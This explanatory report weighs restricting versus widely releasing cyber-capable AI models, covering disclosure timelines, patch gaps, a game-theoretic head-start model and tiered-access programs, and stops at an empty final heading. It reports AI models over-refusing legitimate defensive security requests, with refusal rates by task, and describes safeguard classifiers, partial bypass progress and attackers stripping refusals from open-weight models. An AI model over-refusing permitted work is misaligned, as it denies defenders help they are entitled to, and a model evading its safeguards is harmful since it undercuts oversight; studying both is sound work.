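# Cybersecurity as a Reason to Restrict the Distribution of Capable AI Models

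## How software flaws are fixed and how AI models are distributed

Some AI models can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them. The same skill can help software maintainers find and repair those flaws first. AI developers, security researchers and governments therefore disagree about whether such models should be kept within the developer, given to a vetted group, offered to everyone who accepts certain safeguards, or released for anyone to download. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave only about 40 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Judging such a decision requires some knowledge of how people repair software flaws and what a developer still controls once others are using its model.

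### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone make a system do what it should not. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain unauthorized access or cause some other unauthorized effect.

Suppose volunteers maintain a library, a piece of reusable code, that opens image files. A company builds the library into its document viewer, and a hospital runs the viewer on its office computers. In 2021 one of the volunteers adds a feature but forgets to make it check a number in the file. Everyone who runs the viewer now has the flaw, though it has no visible effect. Security researchers call it a zero-day because the software's maker does not know about it and so has not fixed it. *On the Threat of npm Vulnerable Dependencies in Node.js Applications* (2020), a study of shared software packages, rates the threat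 at this first stage as quite low. The threat rises as more people learn of the flaw.

In 2026 a researcher notices the missing check. *PACE* (2013), a paper on automatically finding security concepts in text, describes three options for the finder. Full disclosure means publishing everything immediately. Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker privately first. Non-disclosure means keeping the flaw secret, so the maker learns of it only when someone uses it in an attack or another researcher finds it.

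Government agencies recommend coordinated disclosure. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and software makers work together, explains that announcing a problem without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until a remedy exists. So the researcher in the invented case writes privately to the volunteers. They check that the report is right, rank it against their other work, then write and test a repair, which the researcher may confirm. They tell the public only after these steps. If many companies' products share the flaw, or the maker does not reply, a coordinator can step in. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) plays that role and, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, tries to have everyone involved disclose at the same time.

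People disagree about how long a flaw should be kept secret. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the agency wrote with US, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, points out that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk. Attackers may find the same flaw on their own, and each additional person who knows about it might leak it. Many finders therefore set a deadline. Under its *90+30 policy*, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in other companies' products, gives the maker 90 days to release a fix, then gives users 30 days to install it before publishing details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days instead of 90.

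AI companies now find software flaws too, and their disclosure rules differ. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day deadline for flaws reported before January 1, 2027. For reports made from that date, the default is 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. After a fix is released, Anthropic would generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed timetable. OpenAI usually waits for the software maker's consent before disclosing a flaw, with exceptions for cases such as active exploitation or a maker who does not act.

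Suppose the volunteers release a repaired library 40 days after the report. The hospital is still exposed, because it uses the library only through the viewer. The viewer's maker ships an update containing the repair on day 75, and the hospital installs it on day 110. The patch gap is the time between a repair becoming visible and its installation on the systems that need it, which here is 70 days. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls the first part of this gap the "upstream patch gap", when a repair exists but the company responsible for shipping it to users has not yet done so. Here that part lasts 35 days. If Project Zero had reported this flaw and counted from the library's release, it would have published details 30 days later, on day 70. That is five days before the updated viewer was available and 40 days before the hospital installed it.

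During the patch gap the flaw is an N-day, meaning it is publicly known and usually has a repair, but is still present on some systems. Attackers can use the repair to find the flaw, since anyone can compare the new code with the old. CISA and its partners still advise software makers against fixing flaws without disclosing them, because users are far less likely to install an update when nobody has told them why it matters.

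Real cases do not always follow this order. A flaw can become public while no repaired version exists, as *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) documents for software packages in Maven, a distribution system for Java code. Attackers can also exploit a flaw at any point. Someone might have found the missing check in 2022 and exploited it secretly for years, found it independently during the embargo, or worked backward from the repair on day 41.

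Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) extends an older framework that lists nine dates in a vulnerability's life, from its introduction to the day an organization installs the fix. The paper adds a tenth event, observed exploitation, which means that someone has carried out an attack. It treats this separately from the publication of an exploit, which shows only that an attack is possible. The installation date is the hardest for outsiders to learn, because each organization has its own and does not normally publish it.

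### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and breaking in

"Hacking ability" covers at least three kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes two of these, discovering a vulnerability and developing an exploit for it. In the invented case, discovery is noticing that the library never checks the number. Exploit development is constructing a file that uses this oversight to give an attacker something they want, such as control of the program. Many flaws only cause a crash, and turning a crash into control can take much more skill than spotting the error.

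To carry out an intrusion, the attacker also has to get the file onto a hospital computer, move from there to the machines that matter, and reach the patient records without being stopped. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested individual skills with narrow tasks and the whole sequence with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out an attack from start to finish. These ranges had no active defenders, so completing one does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

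AI may help more with some kinds of work than others, and who benefits depends on which kinds it helps most. Help with finding flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, though defenders benefit only if they can then repair what they find. Attackers use exploits to break in, while defenders use them mainly to check that a suspected flaw is real. An attacker who targets N-days can skip discovery, because the advisory has already described the flaw. Defenders can also carry out whole intrusions as authorized tests of their own networks, but most organizations need repairs more than simulated break-ins.

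### From withheld models to open weights

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's own service or a partner's, and users send requests to it. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes seven levels of access, from a fully private model to one published with its code and training data. Four forms of access matter most to the cybersecurity dispute.

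| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The developer's own staff | Decide whether, when and to whom to release it |
| Tiered access | Vetted users, with cyber functions that the public does not get | Check identities, monitor use, change safeguards, end access |
| General access with safeguards | Anyone with an account | Monitor use, change safeguards, ban accounts, withdraw the model |
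| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Publish new versions, but not update or recall existing copies |

A developer can withhold a model temporarily, to build safeguards or to give chosen defenders access first. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying its model Astra, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026).

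Tiered access is meant to let defenders use capable models first. OpenAI describes its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, as a framework that relies on identity and trust. It gives verified defenders help that the company refuses to others. In August 2026 OpenAI added two tiers under the name Daybreak. The Blue tier offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and the Red tier offers models with special cybersecurity training for tasks such as checking whether an exploit works. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that, even for vetted users, the more permissive models may come with limits on uses that OpenAI cannot see, including those where it keeps no record of requests. Such limits could be awkward for a defender whose code is too sensitive to share.

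General access with safeguards opens the model to the public but blocks particular requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passed certain cyber requests to an older, less capable model. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 alongside it for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. A developer that keeps control of a model's weights can therefore offer the model to different people in different forms.

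Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor use, ban abusive users or strengthen safeguards on copies that other people hold. AISI notes that users can also remove the model's existing safeguards. Websites that host the files can take them down, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a determined person can still get a copy from someone who saved one. Holding a copy also has legitimate benefits. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its own software, and rely on it staying available.

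A head start is the period in which chosen defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. The head start usually lasts no longer than the lag, because one company's restrictions do not bind another company that publishes its weights. It may end sooner, for instance if attackers steal the closed model's weights or pose as defenders.

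### Offense-defense balance and marginal risk

The term "offense-defense balance" comes from the study of war, where scholars use it to judge how likely states are to fight. In cybersecurity it means the resources an attacker needs to succeed compared with those a defender needs to stop the attack. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI itself is mostly neutral between offense and defense but that its uses often are not. Exploiting one existing flaw takes less coordination than defending everything. In the invented case, the attacker needs a single working file, while the defense needs the volunteers, the viewer's maker and the hospital to act in turn.

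The balance between attackers and defenders can change, however, even for the same model. Corsi and colleagues list access and the method of release among the factors that shape it, and it also depends on how the model is used. A model that finds the missing check before any attacker does, and also drafts the repair, helps the defender. If attackers get that model while the hospital is still waiting for its update, the advantage shifts back to them.

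Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If attackers can already do something with last year's open-weight model, a new model that does it equally well adds little risk. The measure is sensible, but Bengio and colleagues describe a known weakness, which is that small increments add up. If each of ten successive releases raises expected losses by 5 percent, every release looks minor next to the last one, yet together they raise losses by about 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Someone who compares a new release with the previous one will therefore find less added risk than someone who compares it with a world that had none of the ten.

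### The restriction argument in four premises

The case for restricting a model on cybersecurity grounds rests on four claims, each of which evidence can support or undermine:

1. The model adds real attack capability, beyond what attackers can already get.
2. Attackers gain more from it than defenders do, at least for a time.
3. Restriction keeps the capability from attackers.
4. The costs of restriction are smaller than the harm it avoids.

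Restriction is worthwhile when *pA* is greater than *D* + *C*, where *A* is the extra harm attackers would do if the model were open to all, *p* is the share of that harm restriction prevents, *D* is the protection defenders lose when they are denied access, and *C* is every other loss from restriction, such as slower research. With invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *D* and 5 for *C*, a restriction that prevents 30 percent of the harm is narrowly worthwhile, but one that prevents 20 percent is not, even though the model is equally dangerous in both cases.

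The claim that attackers gain more than defenders matters more for some restrictions than for others. Withholding a model from everyone deprives all defenders of it, so it is justified only if the harm avoided exceeds the entire defensive benefit. Tiered access aims to keep *D* small by letting vetted defenders use the model. It could be justified even for a model that would help defenders more overall, if the vetting admits most of the people who repair flaws and keeps out most attackers. In the invented case, unpaid volunteers do the repairs, and a program designed for large companies could easily miss them.

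Both sides mostly accept that these skills serve attack and defense, but they disagree about the premises of the case for restriction. A critic might doubt that a new model can do much that older ones cannot, or expect defenders to fix old flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Restriction also achieves less if open-weight models catch up quickly, and it does more harm if it excludes volunteer maintainers and small organizations. It might be justified for three months but not for three years. A developer that holds a model back can revisit the decision as evidence comes in, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

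## The case for withholding cyber-capable models

There are two main arguments for withholding cyber-capable models. The first is that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers, but attackers may benefit first, so the people who repair important software should get a new model before everyone else. A delay of some months would be enough for this purpose. The second is that attackers have advantages that better models do not remove, which could justify keeping some models, or at least their weights, from the public indefinitely.

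### The argument for a head start

Anthropic made the argument for withholding a model temporarily on April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explains the company's reasoning by comparing language models with fuzzers, older tools that feed a program millions of randomly generated inputs and check for crashes, which can reveal flaws. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster, and attackers did. But fuzzers also became a standard defensive tool, and projects such as OSS-Fuzz now run them on important open-source software.

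Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course, because defenders can use a model to fix bugs before new code ships. An attacker can usually search only code already in use. But the researchers think attackers could have the advantage in the short term "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models."

The short-term danger comes largely from flaws in existing software. Mythos Preview found some that were decades old, and at the time of the announcement maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws it had found. An attacker with the same model could use such a flaw as soon as they had a working exploit. Known flaws also become more dangerous. Turning a published patch into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, and Mythos Preview did it faster and without human help. A hospital that takes 40 days to install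 an update now has less reason to hope that few attackers will have an exploit by then.

Defenders might also lose fairly little if the model is withheld. Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could use in April, was already good at finding flaws but almost never managed to write a working exploit on its own. Defenders without Mythos Preview could therefore still find plenty of flaws to repair, and Carlini and colleagues urged them to start. In the inequality *pA* > *D* + *C*, the extra harm from attackers (*A*) would be large and the protection defenders lose (*D*) small. *D* would still be above zero because Mythos Preview found more flaws than Opus 4.6, and more serious ones.

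The fuzzer analogy supports the long-run prediction better than it supports withholding. Anyone can download AFL, one of the best-known fuzzers, and defenders benefited more than attackers without a period of exclusive use. A head start is justified this time only if language models differ from fuzzers in a way that matters, and they do. A fuzzer reports a crash, which a skilled person must still turn into an attack. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. A tool like that could increase the number of capable attackers as well as speed up existing ones.

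### Project Glasswing

Anthropic responded with a program that gave the model to organizations whose repairs reach many other people. When Apple repairs a flaw in its operating system, for example, every user who installs the update benefits. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access.

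Partners agreed to use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source code, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (small units of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations and promised a public report within 90 days.

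Anthropic set no end date for the restriction. It tied wider release to progress on safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. The head-start argument, which is that defenders should have time to repair critical systems first, suggests a different condition. It implies that the restriction should end when defenders have made those repairs, or when waiting longer would no longer help them.

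On June 2, Anthropic added to Project Glasswing about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also forecasts that within 6 to 12 months, many other AI companies would have models of the same class as Anthropic's and might release them without safeguards against misuse. On that forecast, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027, whatever Anthropic did with its own model.

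### The head start as a game

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study how long defenders should have a new AI model before attackers get it. The players are an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first by committing to a window, the number of rounds for which only the defender will have the new model. A window of zero means immediate public release. The lab can also choose an embargo, which leaves both the defender and the attacker with the previous model throughout.

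The defender and the attacker then compete over a few software flaws for 48 rounds, each representing a week. In every round, each side picks one action on one flaw without knowing what the other will do. The defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it, after which users install it over about nine weeks. The attacker can either find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the defender to ship a repair and work backward from it. A better AI model makes each of these steps more likely to succeed in a given week. Once an exploit works, the attacker can use it every week, but the damage shrinks as users install the repair.

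Landolt and colleagues find the best strategies by working backward from the last round, and they do this for every window the lab could choose. The lab then picks the window with the highest payoff:

*Lab's payoff = defender's welfare − (cost of delay per week × weeks the model is withheld from the attacker)*

The defender's welfare is a negative number, made up of the damage from attacks plus a small cost for each action the defender takes.

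A simplified calculation shows why a window helps. If a step has probability *κ* of succeeding each week, it takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly chances are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a repair and 0.37 for testing it. The attacker therefore needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks. The defender needs about 10.2, including one to ship the repair. Doing the same sum with the lower chances for Opus 4.6 gives these averages for a single flaw:

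| Lab's choice | Defender ships a repair | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release (both have Mythos Preview) | Week 10.2 | Week 7.1 |
| Embargo (both have Opus 4.6) | Week 13.2 | Week 11.7 |
| Pre-release (only the defender has Mythos Preview) | Week 10.2 | Week 11.7 |

The defender wins the race only with a pre-release. In the full game with two flaws, the best pre-release window for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate release, it lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units, where one unit is the damage from a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw. The best window is no longer than this because the lab would lose 1.2 units from another 24 weeks of delay, while even keeping the attacker a generation behind throughout would raise the defender's gain by only 0.27 units, to 3.75.

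Pre-release beats an embargo almost automatically in this game, because a pre-release lasting all 48 weeks delays the attacker just as long and costs the lab the same, while also giving the defender a better model. The game leaves out the main reason someone might want an embargo, which is that partners can leak a model or have it stolen. Its attacker never gets the new model early. It also has no rival lab releasing an equivalent model, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work. If a rival published a comparable model in week 8, most of the 24-week window would be worthless.

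The result also depends on repair taking longer than attack, which Landolt and colleagues call the premise of their analysis. This premise is reasonable because defenders must test a repair and wait for people to install it. But the game has only one defender, who always has access to the new model. In reality, some of the people who write repairs, such as volunteer maintainers, may be outside the program.

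The best length for the window is much less certain than the finding that a pre-release is the best choice. Landolt and colleagues could not measure what delay costs a lab, so they chose a value from a range they had tested. With one flaw instead of two, the best window at that value is 12 weeks. GPT-5.1 estimated the weekly chances of success from benchmark results, playing all five simulated experts. When the researchers varied those estimates at random 150 times, a pre-release was still the best choice for Mythos Preview in 95 percent of cases. But those variations reflect disagreement among the simulated experts, so they would not reveal an error the experts all share.

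Taken literally, a 24-week window starting on April 7 would have ended on September 22. Anthropic gave the public access to a model of the same class after nine weeks, but with safeguards on cyber requests. The game does not include the option of releasing a model with safeguards.

### From one withheld model to tiers of access

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general release. A week later it launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone, describing the new safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release." The company had been working on them for months and admitted that they were stricter than ideal. Still, such a quick change is awkward, and it shows how much a restriction that lasts until the safeguards are ready depends on the developer's own judgment.

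Fable 5's safeguards consist of separate AI systems, called classifiers, that look for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Flagged requests went to the older Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of early sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the classifiers, although AISI made some progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic said it aimed to make bypassing the classifiers slow and costly enough that it could notice and respond before anyone bypassed them at scale. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to investigate misuse.

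The change made it possible to restrict functions instead of a whole model. Withholding Mythos Preview had denied the public all its uses. Now a programmer could use Fable 5 to build a website or migrate a large codebase, while the cyber functions remained available only in Mythos 5, the Glasswing partners' version. The change mainly reduced *C*, the inequality's term for losses unrelated to defense.

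In August, Anthropic began offering customers a model's results without access to the model itself. As Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains, a customer can have Mythos 5 scan its code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot ask it for an exploit. This suits the many organizations that need repairs and don't need simulated attacks. It is less useful to a researcher who wants to question the model about a puzzling flaw.

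Since October, Anthropic has offered three tiers of direct access, and it moved the Glasswing partners into the most permissive one. In November, it kept the division between the Fable and Mythos names. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, and organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

OpenAI arrived at a similar system. It justified its August expansion of Daybreak with its own version of the head-start argument, warning that "defenders have a narrowing window to prepare." Axios reported that many defenders were running into frequent refusals from the leading models. In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model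 amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, because of concern that it could make attacks much more powerful in the wrong hands.

The table gives the main terms in late 2026, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the Daybreak overview by OpenAI.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws |
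| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized test attacks and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized test attacks and exploit development, including with special cyber models |

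Open-source maintainers and independent researchers can now apply for Anthropic's lowest tier with a paid plan and government identification, and the company aims to answer within two days. That tier includes Mythos 5.2, so an individual can get defensive help from a class of model that only about 50 organizations could use in April. For the top tier, Anthropic reviews each application in depth together with the US government and sets no target for how long this takes.

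OpenAI's lower tier, Blue, is less permissive with new models. For example, Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but face the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's flagship. Even Red organizations need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. A Blue defender may therefore have no advantage over the general public on the newest model, where an advantage matters most to the head-start argument.

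### The argument for lasting restriction

The head-start argument can justify only a temporary restriction, because under that argument the danger will pass. Anyone arguing for a lasting restriction has to show that attackers will keep their advantage.

One argument for withholding cyber-capable models is that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to cover everything. Suppose a company runs 200 systems, has a 99 percent chance of repairing each one in time, and is breached if it misses even one. Its chance of being breached is 87 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The argument weakens if better tools also help defenders. Raising the chance of repairing each system to 99.9 percent would cut the company's risk to 18 percent. Real networks also have internal barriers, so a breach of one system doesn't necessarily expose the others.

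Landolt and colleagues model the attacker's advantage as a game. Repair takes more steps than attack, so without something to compensate the defender, they write, "the adversary finishes first." When both sides used the same model, upgrading it from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 but barely improved the defender's welfare, from −13.79 to −13.22. They call this a Red Queen's race, in which both sides become more capable and the defender ends up little better off. However, the software in their game starts with flaws that the defender has no chance to remove before release. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win in the long run by removing flaws at that stage, so the game cannot settle which of them is right.

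Old systems are a harder problem for the optimistic view, because fixing new code before it ships does not protect a machine that runs software from 2009. Carlini and colleagues ask companies how they would handle a critical flaw in an application that they acquired by buying its developer and no longer support. An AI model could draft a repair, but someone would still have to test it and install it on every machine. They suggest using models to speed up the move away from such systems. That would shrink the problem over time, but it would not guarantee that every owner acts. In Landolt and colleagues' game, by contrast, every user has installed the repair nine weeks after it ships.

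A developer cannot recall open weights, so a mistaken decision to release them is permanent. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a release will bring benefits worth 10 and a 30 percent chance that it will do harm worth 30. Publishing the weights has an expected value of −2 (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30). If the developer instead offers the model as a service and can withdraw it after only a tenth of the harm has occurred, the expected value with the same probabilities is 6.1 (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3).

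This reasoning is strongest for systems that will never be patched. A model that can attack such a system today will still be able to attack it in ten years, even if defenders have better tools by then. The reasoning is weaker when someone else is about to publish an equally capable model, because withholding then prevents only the harm that would occur before that release. Irreversibility therefore matters most for the developer who would be first to publish weights at a new level of capability. The example also leaves out the benefits that only open weights offer.

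People who accept parts of this argument do not necessarily accept its conclusion. Landolt and colleagues believe attackers have a structural advantage, yet they recommend giving defenders early access and then releasing the model. Carlini and colleagues worry about old systems but expect that in the long run "defense capabilities will dominate." Anthropic hopes Glasswing can help give defenders a permanent advantage. The lasting version of the argument is therefore more convincing as a reason for caution about publishing weights than as a reason for withholding every capable model from the public.

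### Commercial interest

The companies that make these arguments also sell closed models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a way for them to control their most capable models while still making money from them, and notes that it gives them a say in which defenders get the best tools. Warnings about open weights also discourage the use of competing models that anyone can download and run. The block on distillation slows the spread of attack skills and also makes it harder for a competitor to copy the product.

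Their interests do not always favor restriction. A company that withholds a finished model gives up revenue from it, and Landolt and colleagues warn that a lab weighing its own cost of delay may choose a shorter window than is best for society. A self-interested developer might therefore release its own models too soon while favoring excessive restrictions on other developers' models. Glasswing is hard to explain by any single motive. Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million of free use, but those who kept using Mythos Preview afterward would pay more than twice what the company later charged for Mythos 5.

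## The case for distributing them widely

People who oppose restriction mostly accept that capable models help attackers, but they argue that restriction keeps the models from defenders more than from attackers. Joshua Saxe made this argument in a series of essays in 2026. Saxe founded the team at Meta that measured the hacking abilities of AI models and has since co-founded a security company, Abundant Security.

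### Saxe's argument

Attackers and defenders can use the same model, so Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that what matters is who adopts it, how, and how fast. He thinks defenders start with some advantages. They far outnumber attackers and together have far more of the chips that run AI models. They also control the software under attack, so they can use a model to test it before release.

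Attackers may gain little from capable AI models. Saxe recalls in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that when his employers ordered penetration tests, which are authorized attacks on a company's own network, the testers reached their goals alarmingly often. A skilled team that can already get into almost any company gains little from another way in. Saxe argues that if a shortage of unknown flaws had been holding attackers back, AI should by now have caused a visible surge in breaches, and he sees none.

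Attackers also have reason to avoid closed models because the provider logs what they do. Even if they get past the safeguards, those logs may later expose their methods and targets. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, compares this to hiding in a panopticon, a prison where guards can watch every cell. Attackers can avoid this monitoring by running an open-weight model privately, and they can train it to stop refusing. According to AISI, the best open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier.

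Restrictions on closed models would therefore mainly affect defenders. Saxe thinks that *A* and *p* are small and *D* is large in the inequality *pA* > *D* + *C*. He concludes that developers should make strong cyber functions widely available in closed models, while monitoring for abuse and responding to it quickly. He says he would support locking down a model if there were evidence for doing so.

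The claim about skilled attackers is open to doubt, because AI may let them attack more targets even if it hardly improves their success rate. Suppose a team attacks 10 companies a year and gets into 9. A higher success rate can add only one more, but if AI lets the team attack 30 companies a year, it gets into 27 at the old rate. Saxe accepted something like this in a later interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. He suggested that criminals might become about three times more productive, as software engineers have, and thought it reasonable to assume that cybercrime would get much worse. He still expected AI to favor defense if defenders used it fully.

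Saxe had argued in March that AI security tools were giving attackers the advantage, because defensive tools lagged behind tools for finding flaws. His two positions are compatible if wider access lets defenders catch up, but overworked security teams may be slow to adopt anything new. Many of the weaknesses he wants them to fix are basic, such as exposed administration pages and out-of-date software. Older models could probably help with those, so defenders may lose less than he thinks when a developer withholds its best model.

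Having more chips may not be decisive either. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that the rising cost of running the best models could favor attackers. Suppose a thorough scan costs $500 per program. A company with 10,000 programs would need $5 million to scan them all, while an attacker with $10,000 could scan 20 and needs only one to have a useful flaw. Sharing repairs helps defenders, since one scan of a common library protects everyone who installs the fix.

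### Whom restriction delays

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) uses a mathematical model to test the claim that the burden of restriction falls on defenders. When a developer withholds an AI model, each group of potential users looks for a substitute, such as a rival's model or a stolen copy. A group that finds one at a constant rate of *λ* per year waits 1/*λ* years on average. A public release after *t* years would give the group something new only if it still had no substitute, which has probability *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>.

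| Group | Assumed rate *λ* | Average wait | Chance of no substitute after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | Very long | Nearly 100% |

With these rates, restriction delays defenders more than the most capable attackers, as Saxe argues. But it delays opportunistic attackers, who have little money or skill, most of all. Whether release is better depends on how much harm these attackers would do and how much protection defenders would add. The rates are assumptions, and when Commey varied them along with the model's other inputs, each of four policies, from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions, came out best under some inputs. The rate for opportunistic attackers is especially doubtful, because restriction would not delay them long if they could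 download a model that is nearly as good for free.

### Why defenders need attack skills

A security team with 300 reported flaws and time to repair 20 has to work out which ones an attacker could use. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, argues that nobody can rank flaws or plan a defense without understanding the attack. Testing requires the same knowledge, because the surest way to check a repair is to try the attack again. After a break-in, responders have to read the attacker's commands and malicious programs to learn what the attacker reached.

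A safeguard that blocks conversations about attacks will also block some defensive work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refused 2,390 legitimate requests from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests, counting answers too vague to act on as refusals, and the rate varied greatly by task.

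| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses in advance) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused students more often when they said their work was authorized, rejecting 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6 percent of the rest. The two groups of requests may have differed in other ways, but deleting the mention of authorization from the first group lowered its refusal rate to 13.7 percent. There is some reason to distrust such claims, since attackers also make them. All three models in the study date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

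Tiered access partly solves this problem, because the developer does not have to rely on what users type. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that OpenAI planned to extend its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defense requires attack skill, but they favor tighter control over who has it. They want researchers to build AI agents that can attack, confine them to audited cyber ranges, and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend.

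Baloo's case for wide access is more about who gets left out. She accepts that restricting access can slow the spread of attack skills to less capable people. But large companies can hire experts to make up for a missing tool, while small companies and public institutions usually can't.

Supporters of wide access also point to earlier disputes over security tools. Like Carlini and colleagues, Saxe cites fuzzing, and he adds the exploit toolkit Metasploit and Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. Each time, he writes, people feared that attackers would gain, but the argument that defenders would benefit proved correct. He and Baloo also cite the export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which Baloo says mainly delayed defenders. That comparison is loose, because encryption protects data and cannot break into anything. Metasploit is a closer match, but Schneier (2026),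 in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, observes that ready-made tools increased the number of potential attackers, because people with little skill could use what others had written. Someone also had to direct those tools. Zhuo and colleagues point out that older automated tools follow fixed rules to exploit known flaws, while AI agents can adapt to an unfamiliar system and find new ways in with little human help.

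### The Hugging Face incident

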